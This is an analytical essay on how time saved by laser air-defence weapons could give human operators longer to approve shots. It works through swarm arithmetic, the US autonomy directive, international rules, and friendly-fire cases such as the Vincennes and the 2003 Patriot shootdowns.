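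A second spent on waiting is no longer available for the other uses, and it also lets the threat come closer:

distance lost = threat speed × seconds waited

Waiting 10 s lets a 50 m/s drone come 500 m closer, the cruise missile 2.5 km and a 900 m/s missile 9 km.

A few of these uses can be combined. A commander who fires as early as before gets a kill farther out if the shot works and time for a second attempt if it fails. The same seconds can't also go to a longer decision, because the commander has to hold fire while deciding. Sprint's designers chose to hold fire to help computers sort the targets, not to give people longer to decide.

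How a commander uses the saved seconds matters only when time is short. If a single drone is detected at 15 km, the decision margin is about four minutes, so the commander can spend a minute deciding and still have time for several shots. When a swarm attacks, however, every second spent on one drone delays the shot at the next.

### One laser against a swarm

A saturation attack involves more simultaneous threats than the defence can engage in the time available. Lasers are vulnerable because each can engage only one target at a time, and the Congressional Research Service lists saturation among their main limits.

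Suppose a swarm of drones flies at 50 m/s towards a defender whose laser reaches 5 km. The defender has to stop them before they come within 1 km, and they take 80 s to cover the 4 km in between. The laser needs 5 s of dwell on each drone and 2 s to re-aim, so it can stop one every 7 s, or 11 in the 80 s.

Now suppose a person must approve each shot and takes 10 s to do so, which is within the 9 to 15 s that Vice Admiral Cooper gave for a destroyer captain in the Red Sea. The result depends on whether the laser sits idle during the approval.

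| How the person approves | Drones stopped if approvals start when the swarm comes within reach | Drones stopped if the first approval is ready by then |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 11 | 11 |
| Laser waits for each approval | 4 | 5 |
| Person approves the next drone while the laser fires | 7 | 8 |

If the laser has to wait for the person, each drone takes 17 s instead of 7 s, and the laser loses more than half its capacity. If the person works on the next drone while the laser fires, the laser can start a shot every 10 s.

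A faster laser doesn't stop more drones when the person approving targets is slower than the laser. If a more powerful beam cuts the dwell from 5 s to 3 s, a laser that needs no approval stops 16 drones instead of 11. If one person approves targets while the laser fires, the total stays at 8. Two lasers with a 5 s dwell could stop 22 drones without approval, but one person would still supply only one approval every 10 s. The second laser would then stop no additional drones, and the Navy estimated in 2021 that a 60 kW laser would cost about $100 million.

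This argument for taking the person out assumes that nobody starts deciding until the swarm is within reach. If the defender detects the drones at 15 km, they take 200 s to fly to the 5 km line. That is enough time for 20 separate approvals, or 18 if tracking and identification take the first 15 s. The laser can stop only 11 drones, so the person no longer limits how many are stopped.

Much less warning would be enough, because the person can give later approvals while the laser is firing at earlier drones. The 11 approvals take 110 s in total, but with a 40 s head start each one is ready by the time the laser can fire at that drone. For drones flying at 50 m/s, this means identifying them at 7 km, which requires detecting them at about 7.8 km.

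The calculation depends on several favourable assumptions:

- **Early identification.** The sensors must tell the person what each drone is while it is still at least 7 km away. Small drones are hard to see at that distance, so an early approval may rest on weaker evidence.
- **No late arrivals.** All the drones are visible from the start. If another group appears from behind a hill at 3 km, it reaches the 1 km line in 40 s. After 15 s of tracking and identification, the laser has time for three of them without approvals and for one with them.
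- **Approvals that stay valid.** Someone might approve a drone three minutes before the laser fires at it. In that time it could turn away, or a friendly aircraft could fly into the beam's path, so the crew needs a way to withdraw an approval.
- **One approver.** Two people who divide the swarm between them could approve a drone every 5 s, which is faster than the laser can fire. They would have to avoid approving the same drone twice and overlooking another.

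With early warning, then, the person can have as long as the laser needs, but that time comes from better detection, not from the laser's speed.

### One approval for many targets

Under group authorisation, one human approval covers several targets, or every target that meets set criteria. If a person takes 10 s to approve the whole swarm after it comes within reach, the laser has 70 s left and stops 10 drones. That is one fewer than with no approval, and six more than with a separate approval for each shot.

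The defender gives up checking each drone separately. If one of the objects is a friendly drone on its way home, the person has to notice it in the same 10 s they have for reviewing everything else. Narrow criteria can reduce this danger. An approval might apply only to objects of a certain size and speed, in one sector and for the next two minutes, and exclude anything that behaves differently from the rest. The US Navy's doctrine statements for automatic fire already set such criteria for sectors around a ship.

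Group authorisation may also leave more time for the doubtful cases. If nine of eleven drones took off together and fly in formation, a person could approve those nine in 10 s and then spend 30 s on each of the other two. The laser would need 63 s for the nine, so the person would finish both longer decisions before it was done.

High-power microwave weapons make it harder to decide on each drone separately. They disrupt drones' electronics with a beam wide enough to cover several at once. A person who fires the beam approves an attack on everything vulnerable inside it, so separate approval for each drone would mean little. *A Multi-physics Simulation Framework for High-power Microwave Counter-unmanned Aerial System Design* (2026) credits one such weapon, Epirus's Leonidas, with complete success against swarms of up to 49 drones, but this claim is second-hand and doesn't establish how the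 weapon would perform in combat.

### Where designers have put the time

Design studies for laser weapons mostly propose using saved time to stop more targets. In *Increasing the Kill Effectiveness of High Energy Laser (HEL) Combat System* (Fiedler, 2015), for example, a student team at the Naval Postgraduate School proposed automatic kill assessment for a ship's laser. Sensors would watch the target during the shot for damage or a change in its movement, and the laser would turn to the next target as soon as the current one stopped being a threat.

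The team compared this with a laser that keeps firing until the target hits the water. In their model, the time saved is the time the target takes to fall:

time saved = √(2 × height / acceleration of gravity)

| Target | Height | Firing until it hits the water | Firing until it stops being a threat | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-flying drone | 4,572 m | 32.1 s | 1.6 s | 30.5 s |
| Low-flying armed drone | 500 m | 12.1 s | 2.0 s | 10.1 s |
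| Anti-ship cruise missile | 5 m | 9.4 s | 8.4 s | 1.0 s |

Assessment saves a great deal of time on a drone at high altitude and very little on a missile just above the waves. A gun can't save time in this way. The team calculated that the Phalanx gun fires a 200-round burst in 2.7 s, but the first round takes 3.3 s to reach a target 3.6 km away, so the whole burst has left the gun before anyone can see whether it is working.

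To measure the benefit, the team simulated attacks by 50 randomly chosen threats on a ship with one or two 100 kW lasers, the same number of Phalanx guns and no interceptors. It ran each of four scenarios 1,000 times with automatic assessment and 1,000 times without. The team had decided beforehand that an improvement of more than 25% would justify further study.

The laser's kills rose by between 26% and 37%, with an average of 33%, so the idea passed the test. Kills by lasers and guns together rose by only 21% on average, partly because the guns had already been stopping some of the targets that the laser missed. In one scenario, the ship with two lasers and two guns stopped an average of 49.7 of the 50 threats with assessment switched on, which left almost no room for improvement.

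The true gain is probably smaller. A crew that saw a drone lose a wing would be unlikely to keep the beam on it for another 30 s, so the comparison makes the existing method look worse than it is. The model also left out weather and re-aiming time, and the team had yet to find a reliable way to recognise when a target was no longer a threat. If the sensors stop the beam too early, a damaged drone may keep coming while the laser is aimed at the next one.

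In the simulated engagements, the laser fired once it recognised a target, without waiting for a person's approval, and used all the saved time for the next shot. A designer could instead have asked how much longer a person could spend on each target while the ship still stopped as many threats as before.

The model's assumption about cooling gives a person more time to approve each shot than the 7 s laser does. Fiedler's team assumed that the laser cools for one and a half times as long as it fired. A laser with a 5 s dwell would then need 7.5 s to cool, so it could start a shot only every 12.5 s. If it re-aimed while cooling, it would stop seven drones in the 80 s window. A person who takes 10 s to approve each shot would not reduce that number, provided the first approval was ready in time.

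### Choosing which drones to shoot

The order in which a laser engages drones can matter as much as how quickly it stops each one. Edwards, whose software predicted the outcome of simulated battles between a ship and a drone swarm, compared two rules for choosing the laser's targets. One was to always fire at the nearest drone, and the other was to ignore drones that could not damage the ship.

In 273 battles with randomly chosen swarms, the ship survived 106 of 161 (66%) when it fired at the nearest drone, and 100 of 112 (89%) when it fired only at dangerous ones. The nearest-first rule failed when harmless drones flew in front and kept the laser busy while drones with bombs or missiles came within range. The swarms differed from battle to battle, so the rule may not explain the whole difference, but the result makes sense because firing at harmless drones leaves less time for dangerous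 ones.

Edwards's proposed aid would recommend one of these rules for the whole swarm. A person could accept the recommendation once, before the shooting starts, and let software decide the order of the shots. This resembles group authorisation and uses very little of the decision margin. The approach also depends on knowing which drones are dangerous. The simulation provided that information, but a real crew would have to work it out from radar tracks and distant images.

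The software's predictions were less reliable than its 96% accuracy suggests. Edwards appears to have measured that figure on the 420 battles used to train the final version. He tested earlier versions on two sets of 69 new battles, and each time the software predicted 60 correctly, or 87%. In the second set, eight of the nine errors were predictions that the ship would survive when it was in fact destroyed. Some of those battles involved swarms unlike any in the training data, such as a large group of explosive drones behind a screen of fighters. An enemy would have good reason to send a swarm that the training data did not cover.

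### When it pays a laser to wait

More recent work suggests that a laser should sometimes wait before firing, which could give a person time to decide without weakening the defence. *Dynamic Resource Target Assignment Problem for Laser Systems' Defense* (2025), by researchers at China's Air Force Engineering University, simulates five lasers against 50 drones that arrive in five waves. A separate software agent controls each laser and repeatedly chooses between firing at a particular drone and waiting. The agents learn by trial and error over many simulated attacks.

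Waiting for drones to come closer can be worthwhile because the dwell time grows roughly with the square of the distance, and each laser in the simulation stores a limited amount of energy. Suppose the 100 kW laser from the earlier examples stores enough energy for 20 s of firing. At 5 km, with a dwell of 3.4 s, it could stop five drones. At 2 km, with a dwell of 0.4 s, it would have enough energy to stop 50, though it would run out of time before it stopped them all.

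The agents learned to delay their shots and to divide the drones among themselves. Across 100 runs in each setting, they stopped 99.7% of the drones in clear rural conditions, 91% on a coast and 79% in a desert, against comparison figures of 73%, 67% and 51%. The researchers had given the agents a small reward for waiting, especially early in an attack, so the simulation doesn't show that the agents would have learned to wait without it.

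If the laser should wait anyway, a person can use the wait to study the drones. Letting the swarm come from 5 km to 4 km gives the person 20 s. But if energy is not the limit, because the ship can supply power and cooling continuously, waiting loses shots. At a fixed 7 s per drone, the laser could stop two drones in those 20 s.

The benefit also requires easy targets. The study covers small commercial drones in reasonable weather, and the researchers exclude supersonic targets and highly manoeuvrable military drones. They also assume that a fast mirror can switch the beam between drones in less than 0.05 s if the drones are close together in the sky, whereas the Congressional Research Service allows several seconds. With almost no re-aiming time, the laser in the swarm example could stop 16 drones instead of 11, and a person who approves each one would fall even further behind.

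### How an attacker can respond

An attacker can take back much of the saved time by changing the swarm. In *Modelling performance of uncrewed autonomous system swarms against directed energy weapon systems*, the Australian defence scientists Hock and Weinberg (2025) simulate swarms that mix ordinary drones with better-protected ones and unarmed decoys, and search for the mixture that delays the laser most. Their abstract gives no figures, so the table uses the swarm example to show the size of the effects. It assumes that the first approval is ready when the swarm comes within reach, except when the defender detects the swarm late.

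| Attacker's change | Drones stopped without approvals | Drones stopped with one person approving alongside the firing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 8 |
| Twice the speed, 100 m/s | 5 | 4 |
| Protection that doubles the dwell to 10 s | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Low approach, detected at 3 km | 3 | 1 |
| Attack in fog that blocks the beam | 0 | 0 |

Tougher drones remove the person's disadvantage, because the laser needs 12 s for each drone and the approval takes only 10 s. The low approach puts the person at a disadvantage by taking away the early warning that would have let them prepare.

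Modest changes by the attacker can cancel an improvement in the laser. Cutting the dwell from 5 s to 3 s raises the number of drones stopped without approvals from 11 to 16, but if the drones fly at 70 m/s instead of 50 m/s, the number falls back to 11. The attacker could also offset the gain by sending five more drones. A single cruise missile flying about 6% faster uses up the 5 s that the laser saved.

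These changes have drawbacks for the attacker. Hock and Weinberg assume that better protection makes a drone slower or easier to detect, and the Chinese researchers note that a very fast drone can carry less. An attacker might therefore have to accept a smaller warhead, a shorter range or fewer drones. Imposing these limits is a benefit of the laser, even if the defender gets no more time to decide. Sending more drones avoids most of them, provided the attacker can afford the extra drones and launch them together.

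Decoys are a special case because crews can defeat them by spending time on identification. Suppose 11 armed drones fly with 8 decoys that look the same from a distance. If the laser shoots down 11 of the 19 at random, about five armed drones get through on average. If the crew spends the first 10 s of the window identifying the decoys, the laser still has time to stop ten armed drones, and one gets through. Identification is then a better use of those 10 s than firing, provided the crew or its software can tell armed drones from decoys.

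Bad weather can remove the whole gain. An attacker who can choose the day can wait for fog, although drones that find their targets with cameras may have trouble in it too. Laser Wars gives weather and dwell time as reasons to pair lasers with interceptors and other weapons under shared command software. On a foggy day the crew has to work to the interceptor's deadline, which is 86 s after detection in the running example. A crew used to waiting until the laser's deadline of 91 s would give the order 5 s too late.

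## Who decides how the saved time is used

The fourth premise is that designers, commanders and rules let a person use the saved seconds. Other people decide most of this before combat, so the operator at the console has little say in it.

- **Requirements.** Officials decide how many targets a weapon must stop and whether it needs a mode that fires without approval. In the swarm example, a requirement to stop 11 drones in 80 s would rule out a separate 10 s approval for each one, unless the person could start early.
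- **Software.** Designers decide how early a recommendation appears, what evidence comes with it and what happens if nobody responds.
- **Orders.** Commanders set the rules of engagement, choose the mode and enter the criteria for automatic fire.
- **Training.** Instructors teach crews to approve recommendations quickly or to question them.

Project requirements don't always include human oversight. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon projects that use artificial intelligence (AI), some to identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The guidelines are not binding and some of the projects were at an early stage, so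 the survey indicates only roughly how designers treat oversight.

### The American directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum time for that judgment and doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

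It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, though software may track them, rank them and time the shot.

Under the directive's definitions, a laser is semi-autonomous if a person approves the particular formation of drones it shoots down. It probably counts as autonomous if the person approves anything of a certain size and speed that enters a sector, because that is a general class of targets, not a specific group.

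Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive waives this review for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles and ships, or bases with people on them, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Such weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people, and their operators must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Testing, legal review, training and the standard of human judgment still apply to these weapons.

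A separate waiver covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment and doesn't require an operator to supervise. A dazzler that blinds a drone's camera might qualify, but a laser that burns off the drone's wing probably would not.

A fast weapon can make supervision harder. An interceptor fired at the cruise missile as soon as the track is ready flies for about 22 s. A supervisor can use that time to notice a mistake, if the crew can destroy or divert the interceptor in flight. The 100 kW laser needs only 0.4 s of dwell at 2 km, so the supervisor must stop it before the beam comes on. To allow this, the software would have to indicate its target and then wait, which uses some of the time the laser saved.

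The directive may soon change. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it by 3 September and to review it every year. The directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. On 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive as Pentagon policy. No replacement appears to have become public since.

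Some members of Congress want to keep the existing safeguards. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit human judgment. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write the 2023 directive into law, according to Small Wars Journal. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like. In November the House and Senate were still negotiating the final text.

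### Whether a laser weakens the case for automatic fire

The directive's waiver reflects two arguments for automatic fire. An attack may leave too little time for a person to decide, or it may bring too many targets. A weapon that saves time weakens the first argument only slightly, and it should leave the second as strong as before.

The argument from time weakens only where a person would have enough time to decide with the laser but not with the interceptor. The table assumes that a person needs 10 s to decide. As before, it also assumes 15 s for tracking and identification, 5.9 s for the interceptor's launch and flight, and 0.4 s of dwell for a laser that is already aimed.

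| Threat | Interceptor leaves at least 10 s | Laser leaves at least 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile detected at 25 km, keep-out range 2 km | If it flies at up to 745 m/s | If it flies at up to 905 m/s |
| 50 m/s drone, keep-out range 2 km | If detected at 3.5 km or more | If detected at 3.3 km or more |
| 50 m/s drone, laser may finish at 500 m | If detected at 3.5 km or more | If detected at 1.8 km or more |

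In the first row, the laser changes the result only for missiles flying at 745 to 905 m/s. These are supersonic missiles, which neither HELIOS nor Iron Beam is known to have destroyed. The largest change, in the last row, comes mostly from letting the drone fly closer.

A laser can also create decisions that a person is too slow to make. In the earlier example, a commander who tried the laser first had 0.1 s left to order the interceptor if the laser failed.

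A faster laser can strengthen the argument for dropping separate approvals against a large swarm, because it loses more kills to them. In the swarm example, it lost eight of a possible 16 kills, while the slower laser lost three of 11. But early detection removed the slower laser's loss, so a large swarm is not in itself a reason to stop asking for approval.

The extra time has even less legal effect. Either a time-critical or a saturation attack is enough for the waiver, and the directive defines neither term. The waiver depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, not on how many seconds remain in a particular engagement, so a laser intended for use against swarms could qualify even if it gave its crew plenty of time.

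Commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon outside the roles covered by the waivers. Automatic fire at a single slow drone detected at 15 km would be hard to justify as defence against a time-critical or saturation attack.

### The Red Cross and the United Nations

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants stricter international rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it called for a ban on those that target people and those whose effects people can't adequately predict. For the rest, it wanted limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also suggested allowing them only where no civilians are present, and wanted people to supervise them closely enough to intervene in time.

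A laser that fires automatically at missiles for a few minutes over open sea might meet these conditions, but the same laser beside a busy air route might not, even if it saved its crew a lot of time.

Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva since 2014, under the United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. The governments' expert group had the more modest task of drafting elements of a possible agreement by consensus and reporting to a review conference in November 2026. No binding treaty was in force by late that month. The group's drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which, like the American standard, does not specify how many seconds a person should have to decide.

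### How crews set the defences they already have

Several older defences let crews choose how much to automate. Aegis can wait for an operator to approve an engagement, or fire by itself at tracks that meet criteria its officers have entered. Its supervisors can override the automatic pairing of targets with weapons, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

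The Phalanx gun can search for, track and fire at a threat without further orders once its crew has switched it to automatic. It covers the last few kilometres, where a person may have no time to approve firing. Patriot has automatic and semi-automatic modes, but the mode alone doesn't determine how much control a person has. When a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the operator was nominally in control but had less than ten seconds to act, according to ARI.

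Crews have good reason to require human approval before firing near civilian air traffic, and to let weapons fire without it under heavy missile attack. Little public information exists on how often crews use each mode. Vice Admiral Cooper's account of captains having 9 to 15 seconds to decide suggests that at least some engagements in the Red Sea waited for a person's decision, but it doesn't show how many did or how many of the ships' weapons were set to fire automatically.

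Even less is known about the new lasers. HELIOS can receive tracks from Aegis, which makes an automatic mode technically plausible. But neither the US Navy nor Lockheed Martin appears to have said publicly whether Aegis can order the laser to fire without approval. The mode USS Preble's crew used to shoot down four drones in 2025 is not public either.

Rafael's executives have said software chooses between Iron Beam and an interceptor. There appears to be no public account of whether a soldier must then approve the laser shot, how long the soldier has, or what happens if they don't respond. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either laser has given anyone more time to decide.

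A review of Iron Beam's laser alone could miss the most important automation, because the battle management system chooses which weapon to use. CSIS argues for treating a software-driven kill chain as a weapon system itself, which would bring the choice of weapon under the rules on autonomy.

### Two predictions

One prediction is that commanders and developers will use faster weapons to carry out more engagements automatically. The reasoning, set out in an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, is that as long as a person makes the decision, the whole process runs at human speed, however much software accelerates the other steps. An enemy that removes the person can act faster, which puts pressure on everyone else to do the same.

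The piece makes this argument mainly about cyber defence and is more cautious about lethal force, so it is not a forecast about lasers. But the swarm example has the same bottleneck, which is human approval. A navy that buys a faster laser and then finds that it stops no more drones than before will be tempted to remove the individual approvals.

A revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 similarly envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine covers choosing targets to attack, where the case for automatic fire is usually weaker than in missile defence.

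A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Phalanx can select and strike targets by itself in its automatic mode, so the statement is accurate only if it does not cover older automation that follows fixed rules.

The other prediction is that supervised defences can keep human approval when there are few targets or their identity is doubtful. Cowen and Williams come close to this view by proposing "variable autonomy", in which the degree of human control changes with the situation.

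Cowen and Williams want operators to take an active part in decisions, partly because this keeps them alert. People who only watch a reliable system tend to become complacent, especially during long quiet periods, and disregard information that contradicts it. Cowen and Williams would also require a human in the loop during testing, training and early service. Their paper proposes this arrangement but reports no experiment, so it doesn't show that crews would keep to it under pressure.

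Both predictions could come true for different attacks. A single unidentified drone over a shipping lane may leave the crew several minutes to decide, so automatic fire would gain little. A swarm that appears at 3 km leaves almost no time for separate approvals.

The predictions differ on what crews will do on ordinary days with a weapon bought for swarms. The Ship Self-Defense System's semi-automatic mode shows that keeping human approval is technically easy. But a crew that has switched to automatic may see no reason to switch back, because the setting does no visible harm until a friendly aircraft meets the criteria for engagement. The first prediction therefore seems more likely unless someone reserves time for a person to decide.

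### Ways to reserve time for a person

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at ARI, proposes a minimum decision time of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. She relies partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers can't build a basic understanding of the situation in less than about three seconds, and their understanding improves little after about seven. These studies are weak evidence for air defence, where an operator may have to identify an object from a radar track and a blurred image.

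In the swarm example, the laser needs 7 s for each drone, so a person can take five seconds to approve the next target while it fires, and the laser still stops 11 drones. If the laser has to wait for every approval, it stops only six or seven. Against the 900 m/s missile in the earlier comparison, the interceptor leaves 4.7 s for a decision, just short of the minimum. A laser would leave about 10 s, if it could stop such a missile at all.

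Viteznik acknowledges that the delay could give an advantage to an enemy that doesn't impose one. She would let commanders waive it and would exempt the interception of incoming munitions, so her rule would not apply to most missile defence. It is less clear how the rule would apply to drones, because the crew may be unable to tell an attack drone, which is a munition, from a surveillance drone, which is not.

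Commanders could instead require human approval by default for up to a set number of targets. If the limit is seven drones and a person takes 10 s to approve each one, working while the laser fires, the laser can still stop all seven in the 80 s window. However, it stops the last drone 1.25 km away, compared with 2.65 km without approvals, which leaves little time to fire again after a miss.

An attacker who learned the limit could exploit it. Sending seven drones would keep the defence in its slower mode, and adding a few decoys would push it into automatic fire, perhaps while friendly aircraft were nearby. A limit based on the time available would work better than a fixed number of drones, because there is time for 11 approvals when eleven drones are detected at 8 km, but not for even one when two are detected at 1.5 km.

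A cheaper measure is to **log approval times**. The software would record when it made a recommendation, when the person responded and how much of the decision margin was left. If crews usually approved within a second when they had a minute available, they would clearly not be using the saved time to exercise judgment. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", Military Times reported.

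Storing the logs costs little, but someone has to protect and read them. Three of the ten officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects in service, and the Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, KJZZ reports. The records could also be misleading. A slow approval may reflect careful thought or distraction, and crews who know they are being timed may wait before pressing the button.

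The most expensive measure is **testing with realistic crews**. The directive already requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, but a test can meet that standard and still focus mainly on how many threats the weapon stops. To find out whether people use the extra time, testers would need ordinary crews, some of them tired, facing airliners, friendly drones and wrong recommendations as well as attackers. They would also need to repeat the same attacks with more and less time to decide, and count mistaken shots as well as missed threats.

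Such tests take up crews, ranges and target drones, and they delay a weapon that troops may need urgently. The Pentagon could run many of the tests in simulators, though a simulator can't fully reproduce the fear of being hit.

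## What a person gains from more time and from the laser itself

The fifth premise is that a person decides better with more time. This depends largely on what they can find out in the extra seconds. The table gives rough guesses of how long some common checks take if the equipment works and someone is ready to answer. A transponder is a device on an aircraft that sends an identifying code in response to a radio query.

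| Check | Time needed | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Query the transponder | 1 s | A civilian or friendly code |
| Read the altitude and speed again | 3 s | A number that someone misread |
| Look at an image from a camera already on the target | 5–10 s | The object's shape and perhaps its type |
| Ask another unit over an open line | 15–30 s | Whether anyone else recognises it |
| Send a radio warning and watch for a response | 60 s or more | Whether the pilot answers or turns away |

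Five extra seconds are enough to reread a display or repeat a transponder query. Fifteen may be enough to look at an image or ask another unit a quick question, and sixty may be enough to warn a pilot. The 100 kW laser in the earlier examples saves about 5 s on a last shot at 2 km, and doubling the interceptor's speed saves 1.4 s. The defender would have to detect the 250 m/s cruise missile 15 km farther away to gain 60 s.

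Extra time also improves the radar data. Suppose a radar measures an aircraft's altitude once a second, with a typical error of 100 m. The error in the estimated rate of climb is then:

error in climb rate = error of one measurement × √(12 / (n³ − n)) / time between measurements

Here n is the number of measurements. The error is about 5.4 m/s after 15 s of tracking, 3.6 m/s after 20 s, 2 m/s after 30 s and 0.5 m/s after 75 s. If an airliner climbs at 10 m/s, the first 15 s of data are enough to distinguish its climb from an equally steep dive, and more measurements won't help a person who misreads the result.

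### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an attacking fighter. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

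The ship's Aegis system seems to have had the right data. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* cites Pentagon sources who said, before the report's release, that sailors under combat pressure had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to the captain.

The crew also had much more time than a laser would add. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:17 and the ship began sending warnings at 10:19, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, a less authoritative source than the inquiry. An airliner climbing at 10 m/s gains 1,200 m in two minutes, so comparing two altitude readings should have revealed the climb.

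The same account cites the International Civil Aviation Organization's finding that the ship sent its warnings on the wrong frequency, so another minute of warnings on that frequency would have achieved nothing.

Defence secretary Frank Carlucci approved the findings of Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He said the Navy would modify the displays that show critical information about approaching targets and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. These remedies address how people read information under stress but don't give them more time.

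Time pressure probably still added to the stress. With another minute, a calmer officer might have questioned the report of a dive. But someone would have had to doubt what the crew already believed, and people who expect an attack may use an extra minute to look for signs of one.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot operators had less time when their units shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The operator who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds to act, according to the Americans for Responsible Innovation account cited earlier. Another shootdown killed an American pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, a Patriot unit mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

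Fifteen more seconds could have saved the Tornado, but several of the checks in the table would have worked badly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, investigated the Patriot's performance and found well-known but uncorrected problems with the equipment that queries aircraft to identify friendly ones, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The board also blamed an inability to combine the Patriot radar's data with data from other sensors, SpaceNews reported. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army called for a better way for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

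The panel concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. This supports giving people more time, provided they also get better information. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the panel called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

Misidentifying a target can also make a crew think it has less time than it does. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s takes 115 s to travel from 25 km to 2 km away. If the software wrongly predicts that it will dive like a missile at 1,000 m/s, the crew thinks it has only 23 s. Correcting the mistake gives the crew another 92 s, far more than a faster weapon could.

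Training affects what people do with the time. According to the Army briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. Laser crews have had much less practice. Master Sergeant "A", an Israeli reservist whose air defence service was mostly more than a decade earlier, helped work out how to use a laser in combat in northern Israel. He told The Jerusalem Post that his team had to learn in the field and made adjustments with Rafael's developers to increase "shoot-down success".

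His account is evidence that crews can improve a new weapon while using it. But it is about stopping more targets, and the newspaper doesn't report that he had longer to decide or made fewer mistakes about what to shoot.

### Looking through the laser's telescope

A laser weapon needs a good telescope to aim, and the telescope can also help the crew identify a target before firing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Navy wanted its HELIOS laser to help with combat identification as well as shoot down drones. The laser that destroyed a mock cruise missile at White Sands in 2022 could also use its telescope to help identify targets.

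The size of the smallest visible detail is roughly the blur angle multiplied by the distance. If turbulence and shaking blur the image by ten millionths of a radian, the smallest visible detail is 2 cm across at 2 km, 5 cm at 5 km and 20 cm at 20 km. A drone 30 cm across would span 15 such details at 2 km but only six at 5 km. An airliner 50 m long, seen from the side, would span 250 even at 20 km, which should be enough to tell it from a fighter.

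The crew can watch a target through the telescope long before the beam can reach it. If they start watching the 250 m/s cruise missile at 15 km, they have 40 s before it comes within 5 km. In clear weather, such a telescope might have corrected the Vincennes crew's mistake, if someone had pointed it at the airliner and believed the image. A separate camera could do the same job without a laser, but fog would block the view through either.

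Studying targets before firing can also reduce the number the laser stops. If the crew in the swarm example spends 5 s looking at each drone through the laser's telescope before firing, the laser stops six drones in 80 s instead of 11. A second telescope would avoid most of this loss because the crew could study the next drone while the laser burned the current one.

### Starting with a milder step

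A laser also lets a crew respond to a target without destroying it. The Congressional Research Service describes a sequence that runs from a warning, through reversible jamming of the target's sensors and limited damage, to disabling the target. An interceptor with an explosive warhead doesn't give the crew these options.

In *Directed-Energy Weapons* (2021), Cannin, a US Air Force major, argues that escalating in steps gives people more time before they use lethal force. He thinks that the present choice between doing nothing and using a conventional weapon forces commanders to escalate before they have fully analysed the threat. He proposes starting earlier with non-lethal devices that deter or disrupt, then using lasers to incapacitate, and keeping lethal lasers and conventional weapons until last. He writes that using the non-lethal weapons early would increase "the envelope of time available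 to identify and mitigate a threat".

In this argument, the extra time comes mainly from acting earlier, when the target is farther away. Apollo, the Australian laser, can reportedly blind optical sensors at up to 15 km but destroy targets only within 3 km. A 50 m/s drone takes 240 s to fly between those distances, so the crew could dazzle it at 15 km and watch its response for several minutes. The cruise missile covers the same distance in 48 s and a 900 m/s missile in 13 s, which leaves little time to interpret a response.

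The Navy's ODIN lasers dazzle optical sensors, so they would not affect a missile guided by radar or satellite navigation. A crew that dazzles a drone to test its intent could spend time on the test and still get an ambiguous result. If the drone keeps coming, it may be hostile, or it may be following a programmed route because its operator can no longer see.

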